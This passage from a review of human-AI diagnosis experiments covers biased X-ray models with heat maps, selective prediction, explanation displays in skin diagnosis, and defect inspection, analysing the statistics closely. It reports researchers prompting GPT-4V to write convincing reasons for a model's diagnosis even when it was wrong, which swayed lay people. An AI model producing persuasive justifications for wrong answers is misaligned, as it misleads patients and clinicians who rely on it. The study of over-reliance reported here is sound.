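stretched to the size of the X-ray. A bright patch means that something in that area pushed the score up. It does not tell the reader what that something was.

The researchers wanted the biased models' heat maps to look wrong. For the pneumonia version, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, while the sound model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted the lung. The biased heart-failure model's maps highlighted body fat, co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

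The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 US states, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw heat maps and 231 did not. The researchers also assigned each person one of the three biases, which made six groups. Each clinician was due to see nine patients. The first two came without a model's score, the next six with one (three from a sound model, three from a biased one), and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. The clinicians did not know which model had produced a score.

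The study uses a factorial design, as experiments on skin images also do. Participants were randomised to see the cases with or without heat maps, and each person used both models. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could affect any comparison with them, but should affect the comparison between the two randomised groups much less.

### Model quality against explanation

Unaided clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives accuracy with each model, followed in brackets by the change from that baseline and its confidence interval.

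| | Without heat maps | With heat maps | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9; 0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4% (+4.4; 2.0 to 6.9) | +1.5 |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3; −15.5 to −7.2) | 63.9% (−9.1; −13.2 to −4.9) | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| Effect of switching from sound to biased | −14.2 | −13.5 | |

(The paper calculated the 2.3 from unrounded figures.)

Switching the model changed clinicians' accuracy by about 14 points, whether or not they saw heat maps. Adding heat maps changed it by about 2 points with either model. A hospital would therefore have had several times as much to gain, or to avoid losing, by checking the model as by working on the explanation.

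Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reported that explanations raised accuracy "even more" when the model was sound. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explanations, but the evidence that the heat maps caused this is weak. Accuracy was clearly above the baseline both with and without explanations, which shows only that either form of help was better than none. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and a difference this small between two groups of clinicians could easily be chance.

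The researchers had predicted that heat maps would let clinicians partly recover from the biased model. The maps' effect should then have been much larger with the biased model than with the sound one, but it was larger by less than a point. This does not show that heat maps are useless against bias. At the upper end of the interval, 7.2 points, they would have undone almost two thirds of the damage, and at the lower end they would have done modest harm. The data do make it unlikely that the maps undid all of the damage.

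Clinicians chose the right treatment 70.3% of the time unaided and 55.1% with the biased model. Live Science reports the same 55.1% with and without explanations, so the small recovery in diagnosis, if it was real, did not carry over to treatment, which matters most to the patient.

Without heat maps, most of the drop in accuracy came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist. This fits the study's design, because all three biases raised the model's scores. It is also what one would expect if clinicians relied too much on the model.

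Biased predictions lowered doctors' accuracy more than sound ones raised it, so a model that is right for most patients can still lower accuracy overall. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the sound one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without heat maps, accuracy rises by an average of 2.9 points for the first group and falls by 11.3 for the second. The gains and losses cancel when the second group makes up 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of patients. With heat maps, the same calculation gives about 33%, but that figure depends on differences that may be due to chance. The 20% figure is a rough estimate of how little bias would cancel the benefit of a model this good.

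### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

Two thirds of the clinicians (66.7%) did not know that AI models could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. Clinicians who have never heard that a model can use age as a shortcut for pneumonia have little reason to suspect it when they see a highlighted collarbone. This lack of awareness plausibly explains part of the result, but an average over all the clinicians cannot show how much. Measuring that would require comparing clinicians who knew about bias with those who didn't or, better, running a trial that taught half of them about it.

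Clinicians would have needed more than knowledge of bias to use a heat map as a warning. They have to know that the colours mark what the score depended on, see that the marked area has nothing to do with the disease, and then discard the score. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan announcement that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation ...". The participants were clinicians who treat these patients on the wards, and none were radiologists, who routinely read chest X-rays.

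The form of the explanation probably made this harder. A map that highlights the ribs does not show that the model diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was old, and a doctor could reasonably take it for a blurry map of the lung behind the ribs. The conclusion was also often believable, since older people do get pneumonia more often and obese people do get heart failure more often. The same screen showed the model's ordinary scores for the other two diseases, which may have made the third score look more trustworthy than it was.

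Even a clinician who recognized that the score was biased would still have to assess the patient unaided, because the heat map gives no hint of the right diagnosis. This kind of warning could therefore plausibly recover at most the 11.3 points lost, and only if people could ignore a score they had already seen.

In some ways, the experiment made it easy for explanations to help. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team made the maps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice, which was "surprisingly not the case". Biases in real models can be much harder to see. Jenna Wiens, another researcher on the study, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, and which so learns to treat being female as a sign of lower risk. That bias would lower women's scores. Because the experiment showed heat maps only for scores above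 50, a woman whose heart failure the model missed might have had no map at all.

The experiment did not test every form of transparency. For example, it did not test a warning such as "this model overcalls pneumonia in patients over 80," which, unlike a heat map, would name the group, the disease and the direction of the error. Axios connected the results to new federal rules that required developers to disclose more about how they train clinical AI tools.

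### What written cases cannot show

The doctors were taking an online survey, so they could not re-examine a patient, order another test or see whether a first treatment worked. On a ward, these are chances to catch a bad diagnosis, so the survey may exaggerate the harm from a biased model. But it may also understate that harm. In an editorial published with the paper, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the time pressure on real clinicians to make errors from over-reliance worse.

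The clinicians were also new to the model and used it on six patients. After working with it for months, a doctor might notice, with or without heat maps, that it flagged heart failure in nearly every obese patient, or might get used to accepting its output. The clinicians were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. The study is good evidence that heat maps do not reliably protect clinicians who are new to a model from being misled by it, but weak evidence about effects that take longer to develop.

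### Withholding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians cannot be relied on to reject bad predictions, another option is to withhold those predictions. Software that uses selective prediction shows only the predictions estimated to help and leaves the other decisions to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that a doctor who gets no prediction will decide just as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, later tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine states.

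The task was again to diagnose and treat respiratory failure, with 45 cases based on real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record, and their averaged ratings served as the correct answer. Every participant first handled three cases without AI. For the next six, they were randomly assigned to see all of the model's predictions (125 people) or only some of them (134 people). In place of each missing prediction, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, they had to tick a statement that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

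The researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, which covered three per patient. About three of the 28 were correct, included because a real filter would sometimes hide correct predictions too. The paper's main text describes this as withholding every incorrect prediction, but the appendix reports 91% accuracy for the other 107, so about ten incorrect ones must still have been shown. Even so, no hospital could have a filter this good, because it would need to know the answers already, which would make the model unnecessary.

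The next table covers only the 28 predictions that the filter selected. The intervals are wide because patients varied a lot in difficulty. The tests adjust for the patient and the clinician, so a difference between conditions can be significant even where their intervals overlap.

| On the 28 selected predictions | No AI | All predictions shown | Selected predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
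| Diagnosis correct | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Treatment correct | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatment | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatment | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points for diagnosis and 12 for treatment, and both drops were clearly significant. Withholding them brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy regained less than half of what it had lost, although the remaining gap of 7 points was not significant.

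Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 points above the unaided level (p < 0.05). When patients needed treatment and the model had wrongly scored their disease as unlikely, about as many went untreated with the score hidden as with it shown. Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have read a deferral as a "no", despite the statement they had ticked, or that the diseases that still had a score may have come to mind more easily than the one that didn't. They also point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

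The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but the main text concentrates on treatment, where the side effect is larger. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. The unaided cases also came first again, so clinicians might simply have drifted towards treating less as the survey went on. But missed treatment fell slightly for the other 107 predictions once the AI appeared, which is some evidence against such a drift.

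The effect may also fade with experience. When predictions were withheld, missed treatment was 13 points above the unaided level among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points above it among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and more often physicians, so something other than familiarity could explain it.

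To see the effect on overall accuracy, we have to add back the other 107 predictions, which both AI groups saw. Weighting the published figures by the number of predictions gives approximate totals for diagnosis:

| Diagnosis correct | 28 selected | 107 others | All 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| All predictions shown | 53% | 86% | 79% |
| Selected predictions withheld | 62% | 86% | 81% |
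| Model alone | 10% | 91% | 74% |

So withholding selected predictions added about 2 percentage points overall, beyond the roughly 3 points gained by showing clinicians every prediction. For treatment, the same calculation gives 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the selected ones withheld.

The last row gives a positive estimate of the oversight effect. Clinicians who saw every prediction were about 5 points more accurate than the model, whereas the anaesthetists in the Prescience study were less accurate than theirs. The clinicians were 5 points less accurate than the model on the 107 mostly correct predictions and 43 points more accurate on the 28 mostly wrong ones. But a doctor who ignored this model would also have been 2 points more accurate than it, so the positive estimate is not evidence that the clinicians were especially good at spotting its errors.

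The extra 2 points from withholding came from the filter, which narrowed the predictions doctors saw from a set that was right about 74% of the time to a smaller one that was right about 91% of the time. Explanations cannot account for the gain because neither group saw any, and overrides cannot because a doctor cannot overrule a score that never appears. If a hospital introduced such a filter together with heat maps and compared the package with no AI, it could easily credit the filter's improvement to the heat maps or the doctors' vigilance.

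A real filter would have to estimate which predictions are wrong, for example from the model's uncertainty. Hiding uncertain predictions would not have caught the biases planted in the 2023 experiment, because the model gave a high score to every patient who fitted its rule.

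## Skin diagnosis: varying the explanation and varying the model

The hospital experiments tested only one kind of explanation, the heat map. Researchers have compared several kinds in skin diagnosis, where a case can consist of a single photograph. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several with 153 primary care doctors, 320 medical students and 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The journal figures quoted in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) match those in the preprint.

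### One prediction, four displays

The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Everyone saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, so the model's accuracy was 83.3%, close to the 85% it reached in its own tests.

The doctors and students had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and typed their three most likely diagnoses in order. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first diagnosis, while top-3 accuracy gives credit if any of the three is right. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The model's predictions were right about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers chose cases to produce that rate. In its own tests, the model's balanced accuracy (the average across diseases) was 48% for these four. The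 experiment therefore shows how a good model might help doctors, and this model would probably help them less.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

- the predicted diagnosis and the model's confidence in it
- the same, with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same, with three similar images from the training data
- the same, with a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images

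The plain prediction is the prediction-only arm. All three explanations support whatever the model predicted. The software retrieved only images that carried the predicted label, and the researchers gave GPT-4V the model's diagnosis and asked it to justify that diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. GPT-4V had no access to the workings of the model that made the diagnosis, so its text cannot describe them.

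Xu and colleagues also varied the order, which made eight conditions. In the human-first order, people answered alone, then saw the model's output and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the output straight away, then reconsidered with it hidden. The figures for each display appear to come from the human-first half, where people's first answers serve as the unaided comparison.

### Lay people followed the text in both directions

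Lay people judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the model. Their accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but only half a point on melanomas, so the main benefit of the model was fewer false alarms.

The table shows how many percentage points each display added to lay people's accuracy.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
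| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text produced the largest gain when the model was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Its overall advantage of 2.9 points over the plain prediction could be due to chance (p = 0.10). There is somewhat better evidence that text pushed people towards the model's answer. Neither the extra gain on correct predictions nor the extra loss on wrong ones is significant by itself, but the contrast between them is (p = 0.03). This evidence is still modest, because the researchers tested several contrasts and each person saw only two wrong predictions.

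Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and 11 points more than heat maps, so lay people evidently did not need good reasons to be persuaded. When the model was wrong, even text that the dermatologists rated highly misled lay people, lowering their accuracy by about 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did.

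One of the published examples suggests why. The model mistook an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetric too. A lay person who sees the asymmetry in the photograph may feel that they have confirmed the diagnosis, even though they have checked only one of the reasons for it.

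Text and the plain prediction each raised lay people's confidence slightly, by about 2 points. But when the model was wrong, confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy for people who saw text than for people who saw the other displays.

The oversight effect was −7.5 points, so lay people would have done better by simply copying the model's answers.

### The break-even accuracy

The average benefit of text depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the plain prediction, text added 4.8 points when the model was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If *a* is the model's accuracy, then

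explanation effect = 4.8*a* − 6.5(1 − *a*).

At the experiment's accuracy of 83.3%, this is 4.0 − 1.1, or about 2.9 points, which matches the measured difference. It reaches zero when *a* = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 57.5%. Below that accuracy, lay people would make worse decisions with the same text than with the plain prediction.

The same method gives the benefit of each display over no AI at all:

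| Model accuracy | Plain prediction | Text | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 | +9.9 | +3.7 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 | +2.9 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

(The columns may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The plain prediction stops helping when the model's accuracy falls to about 63%, and the prediction with text stops helping at about 61%. Both thresholds are above 57.5%, so adding text seems to raise lay people's average accuracy whenever the model is accurate enough to be worth showing to them.

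But the average can hide harm to some patients. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients in the majority and only 50% in a minority. Text then adds 3.7 points for the majority and takes away 0.9 for the minority, who would already have been better off without the model. If the minority is small, overall accuracy still rises, so text would look like a success in a trial that reported only that figure.

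The 57.5% figure is imprecise because it comes from uncertain differences. With the researchers' adjusted estimates, it is closer to 55%. The calculation also assumes that people's reactions stay the same, although they might learn to distrust a model that was often wrong.

Xu and colleagues kept the model's accuracy fixed for each task, so they could not test the break-even point directly. Groh and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, giving doctors an assistant that was right either 47% or 84% of the time. Primary care doctors in that study were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. According to Xu and colleagues, the 84% assistant narrowed this gap and the 47% assistant widened it. They suspect that doctors are more likely to accept a wrong prediction when they find the case difficult,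 as they often do with images of dark skin.

So a less accurate model changed the direction of an effect in practice, although the effect was on fairness between patients, not on the value of an explanation. The lay threshold of 57.5% does not apply to Groh's doctors, because a model that is right 47% of the time can be far more accurate than a doctor on an open question with dozens of possible diseases, even though it would be worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

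A study in *JAMA Dermatology* gave groups of people different sources of predictions as they tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Lutton (2026) reports that they named the right condition 7.9% of the time with a web search, 22.8% with an AI tool, and 36.2% with an interface whose answers came from a panel of dermatologists. Better predictions therefore raised accuracy by about 13 points over the AI tool, much more than any explanation did for lay people in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

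### Doctors and the missing 8 points

When the primary care doctors worked alone, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the model's help raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Their top-3 accuracy was 16.1% alone and rose by 43.5 points. The larger rise in top-3 accuracy suggests that doctors often added the model's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

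| Display | Gain in top-1 accuracy (95% interval) | Gain in top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 |

The prediction has a large and clear effect, but the effect of the explanation is much less certain. Doctors gained 8.1 points less with a text explanation than with the plain prediction, but the 95% interval runs from −20.7 to +4.4, so the difference is not statistically significant.

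Text may still have made a difference. The true effects that fit the data reasonably well range from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. If a clinic would adopt text only for a gain of at least 5 points, this result is a reason not to adopt it. But the result doesn't show that text is harmless, because a loss of 10 or even 20 points is still possible. The interval is this wide because the researchers divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, an average of 19 in each.

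The comparison also depends on where each group started. Before either group had any help, the doctors who would see text were about 7 points more accurate than those who would see the plain prediction, by the researchers' adjusted estimates. Random assignment can easily produce such a gap in groups this small. The text group then gained 8.1 points less, so it finished only about 1 point behind.

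Either comparison is defensible. Measuring gains accounts for one group being more skilled than the other, but a group that starts low by chance will tend to gain more. Comparing final scores avoids that problem but ignores real differences in skill. The margin of error on the starting gap was about 12 points either way. If the margin on the final gap is similar, the final scores could not rule out a 10-point benefit from text.

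Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That is true of their average gain in top-1 accuracy, but the final top-1 scores were nearly equal, and heat maps did better than the prediction alone on top-3 accuracy. The data give no good reason to expect text explanations to help doctors, but they do not show that doctors do better without explanations.

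Text did raise doctors' confidence, by 3.5 points, and the heat map raised it by 2.8. The 1.8-point increase with the plain prediction was not significant. With text, the doctors who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI the two were almost unrelated (0.08). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the prediction. In a fairer comparison, limited to cases where the model was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with text than with the other displays. This could be useful even if the diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer the patient or order a test.

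### Did doctors catch the model's mistakes?

When the model was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. Zewe writes that clinicians "caught AI errors", and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall.

A simpler explanation for much of this result is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Alone, they were right in only about 12 of every 100 cases. If they did equally well on the cases that the model got wrong, following it every time would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only about 12 points. Lay people were right in about 70 of every 100 cases, so bad advice could lower their accuracy far more. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would also show no loss of accuracy, despite having followed the model. To find out whether doctors recognised the model's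 errors, researchers would need to count how often doctors adopted its wrong diagnoses.

Even with the model's help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time, while the model's predictions were right about 79% of the time. The oversight effect was therefore roughly −46 points, compared with −7.5 for lay people. Doctors may have had good reason to be cautious, since nobody had shown them that the model was reliable, and its real accuracy was lower than its accuracy on the chosen cases. But rejecting so many correct predictions is still under-reliance, and the same caution would make doctors look resilient to wrong predictions.

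Xu and colleagues compared doctors with medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. Participants counted as deferential if they gave no correct answers on the cases where the model was wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the study found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.04).

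This measure confuses deference with lack of skill. A lay person who ignored the model and was right about 70% of photographs would still misjudge both of the photographs that the model got wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and so count as deferential. For someone who was right 50% of the time, the figure would be 25%. A doctor with a top-1 accuracy of 11.5% who also ignored the model would miss two such cases 78% of the time. These figures assume that the model's errors fall on cases of ordinary difficulty, and the problem is worse if they fall on harder ones.

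The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group scored 65.8% working alone, and the others scored 72.5%. Less skilled people may well rely on the model more, but the definition of "deferential" would produce a similar gap even if they did not.

### Seeing the model's answer first

People might be more inclined to accept a prediction if they see it before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues found that participants deferred more when the AI's prediction came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among doctors who saw text. Columbia DBMI describes this as the weak point in the doctors' firewall.

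The evidence is weak. After adjustment, the increase among doctors who saw text was 12 points (interval −4 to 29), which was not significant, and neither were the increases among lay people. Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the result "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Lay people who answered first finished 0.5 points ahead of those who saw the model first (interval −1.7 to +2.6), and doctors who answered first finished 2.0 points behind (−9.1 to +5.0). The result for lay people rules out a large average benefit from either order, but the interval for doctors is too wide to do so. Making doctors answer first might still be worthwhile for keeping up their skills or recording an independent opinion, but this experiment does not show that it makes their diagnoses more accurate.

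Having more time to think on a second attempt explains little of the 6-point improvement in the human-first group. When lay people in the AI-first group reconsidered their answers with the model hidden, their accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

All of these participants judged a photograph without examining the patient or knowing the patient's history. They also took part in 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model. Newer language models might write better reasons for correct predictions, more persuasive reasons for wrong ones, or both.

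### The same images, three weeks later

Specialists might get more from explanations that use their own vocabulary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76 dermatologists. Each used a model to help diagnose 16 magnified images, eight of melanomas and eight of ordinary moles. The researchers had trained the model partly on dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations could name features that dermatologists look for and outline them on the image.

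The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

This looks like a measured explanation effect, because the same people used the model with and without explanations. But every dermatologist used the plain predictions first. About three weeks later, they saw the same 16 images in the same sequence with explanations added. The 2.8 points therefore include anything else that changed between the two sessions:

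- The dermatologists had practised the task and the software.
- Some may have remembered an image or thought about it since.
- They may have been more attentive in one session than in the other.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first session may have influenced the second and that attention may have varied. They cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, and they did not tell participants that the images were the same. This makes memory a less likely cause of the gain. Practice could still have contributed, since people can get better at a task without remembering any particular case. But practice usually helps less when people do not find out the right answers, so it may not account for the whole gain.

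Reversing the order for half of the dermatologists would have separated the two effects. Let *E* be the effect of the explanations and *P* the effect of coming back for a second session. Dermatologists who start with plain predictions then improve by *P* + *E*, and those who start with explanations change by *P* − *E*. Half the difference between these changes is *E*. Suppose the first group improved by 2.8 points, as in the study, and the second by 0.8 despite losing its explanations. The explanation effect would be (2.8 − 0.8) / 2 = 1 point, and the other 1.8 would come from the second session. If the second group had instead got worse by 2.8 points, the explanations would account for the first group's whole improvement. This calculation assumes that explanations help only while they are shown. If dermatologists kept using what they had learned from them, it would underestimate *E*.

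Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning different people to different displays. This made their estimates less precise, because differences in skill between the groups added noise.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier study from the same group as Chanda's, found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Accuracy was slightly higher, but not significantly. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the clearer gain in 2025. Their new model was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. Any of these, or chance, could have contributed to the difference.

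The 2025 study also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Their gaze settled on more points per image when they disagreed with the model and when they saw an explanation. When they agreed with the model, the average was 14.2 points with plain predictions and 16.7 with explanations. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Without a placebo explanation, it is impossible to tell whether they were using the explanation's content or just had more to look at.

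Accuracy may have risen because the dermatologists followed the model more often. In the same data, they disagreed with it on 109 of 753 eye-tracked cases with plain predictions and on 95 with explanations. The model was right on about 86% of the test images from which the researchers drew these cases, so following it on 14 more cases could have raised accuracy by up to 1.9 points, even if the explanations didn't help dermatologists tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

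## Heat maps and marked-up scans that improved decisions

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments in which people search an image for a small fault. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two preregistered experiments of this kind, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. In each, one group saw only the model's score and the other saw the same score plus a heat map. The group with the heat map made more accurate decisions in both experiments. But *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that they quite often have no effect or even make performance worse.

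### Circuit boards at Siemens

In the summer of 2021, 56 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected pictures of printed circuit boards on a screen modelled on the one they use at work. They were all the employees available on one shift. Six ran out of time and two approved every board. Excluding them left 48 people, with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 pictures, or about ten seconds per picture. Of these pictures, 28 showed a defective board, for example one with a missing or wrong component.

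A model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but they didn't know how accurate it was. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with an anomaly heat map, which colours the places where a board seems to differ from a faultless one. According to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, every worker also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

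The second experiment, in early 2024, used the same two arms. Working online, 113 American radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays showed one. The table gives the results of both experiments. Balanced accuracy is again the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Explanation effect (95% interval) | Model alone |
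|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | +7.7 (3.3 to 12.0) | 95.6% |
| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | +11.0 (3.6 to 18.4) | 92.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.4) | 71.4% |

The heat map greatly improved the factory workers' accuracy without slowing them down, as both groups took about five seconds per picture. It also determined whether human oversight helped. Workers who saw only the score were 7 points less accurate than the model, while those with the heat map were 0.7 points more accurate. About 73% of the heat-map group beat the model, which is consistent with 19 of 26 workers.

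Neither experiment had a group that worked without the model, so the effect of the prediction alone is unknown. A score without an explanation can make people's decisions worse, as it seemed to do in the 2021 fraud experiment. If that also happened in Zug, part of the heat map's 7.7-point gain would only have offset harm done by the score. Both sets of pictures also contained more faults (14%) than these experts normally see.

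### Which predictions people stopped rejecting

The model's published rates imply that it was wrong about only five pictures in each experiment: two missed faults and three false alarms. Workers with the score alone rejected 6.5% of its correct predictions and overruled 86.4% of its wrong ones. With the heat map, they rejected 1.4% and overruled 96.9%. For radiologists, the heat map lowered the share of correct predictions rejected from 27.6% to 17.9%, but it also lowered the share of wrong ones overruled, from 57.7% to 50.8%. Converting these percentages to pictures gives the average number of mistakes per person:

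| | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions followed | All mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 12.7 of 195 | 0.7 of 5 | 13.4 | 5 |
| Factory, heat map | 2.7 of 195 | 0.2 of 5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 12.4 of 45 | 2.1 of 5 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Radiologists, heat map | 8.1 of 45 | 2.5 of 5 | 10.5 | 5 |

(Rows may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.)

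Senoner and colleagues credit the factory gain to workers following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often. Both changes were statistically significant, but most of the gain came from workers rejecting fewer correct predictions. With the heat map, workers corrected the model's errors on only about half a picture more each, on average. Even if all of those corrections were defects the model had missed, which count most in balanced accuracy, they would explain at most about 1 point of the 7.7-point gain.

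The radiologists found about 6.3 of the seven lesions with or without heat maps, so the heat maps helped only on healthy X-rays. They raised false alarms on about 14 of the 43 healthy images with the score alone and on about 10 with the heat map. Compared with the model, radiologists with heat maps found 1.3 more lesions and raised about seven more false alarms. Whether they did better than the model depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed lesion. A radiologist may well accept that trade, since a false alarm usually leads to another scan and a missed lesion can be a cancer.

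The heat maps seem to have helped people choose when to follow the model, rather than just making them copy it more often. If the radiologists had copied the model on a random 37% of the images, their false alarms would have fallen by as much as they did. But the model misses more lesions than radiologists do, so the share of lesions found would have dropped from 90% to about 83%, and balanced accuracy would have risen by only 1.2 points, less than the observed gain. In the factory, random copying could not have raised the average above the model's 95.6%, yet the observed average was higher. The evidence is weaker for the radiologists, because 1.2 points is just inside the interval for their gain.

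### Head scans read three times

A randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 included the missing unaided arm. Its 125 participants, from ten countries, looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024, preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). Fifty were radiologists and 75 were novices, meaning other doctors and medical trainees (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*).

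Everyone read the same 50 scans in three separate sessions: once without advice, once with the model's advice, and once with the advice and marks on the scan. The advice was right for 80% of the scans. The order of the sessions was random, so practice and memory should have affected the three conditions about equally, but the dermatologists in Chanda's study always saw the explanations last.

Yesil reports that when the marked-up advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without advice (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who correctly diagnoses 80% of such scans alone would get about 88% right with this advice. But this comparison combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation.

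It also leaves out the scans with wrong advice. In the example, gaining 8 points on four fifths of the scans raises overall accuracy by 6.4 points. If wrong advice lowered accuracy by 32 points on the remaining fifth, it would cancel that gain.

Yesil's summary gives no accuracy figure for the effect of the explanations alone, only ratings of how useful readers found the marked-up advice and the plain verdict. Readers, especially novices, rated the marked-up advice slightly more useful, but the fraud analysts also felt surer with explanations that did not improve their decisions.

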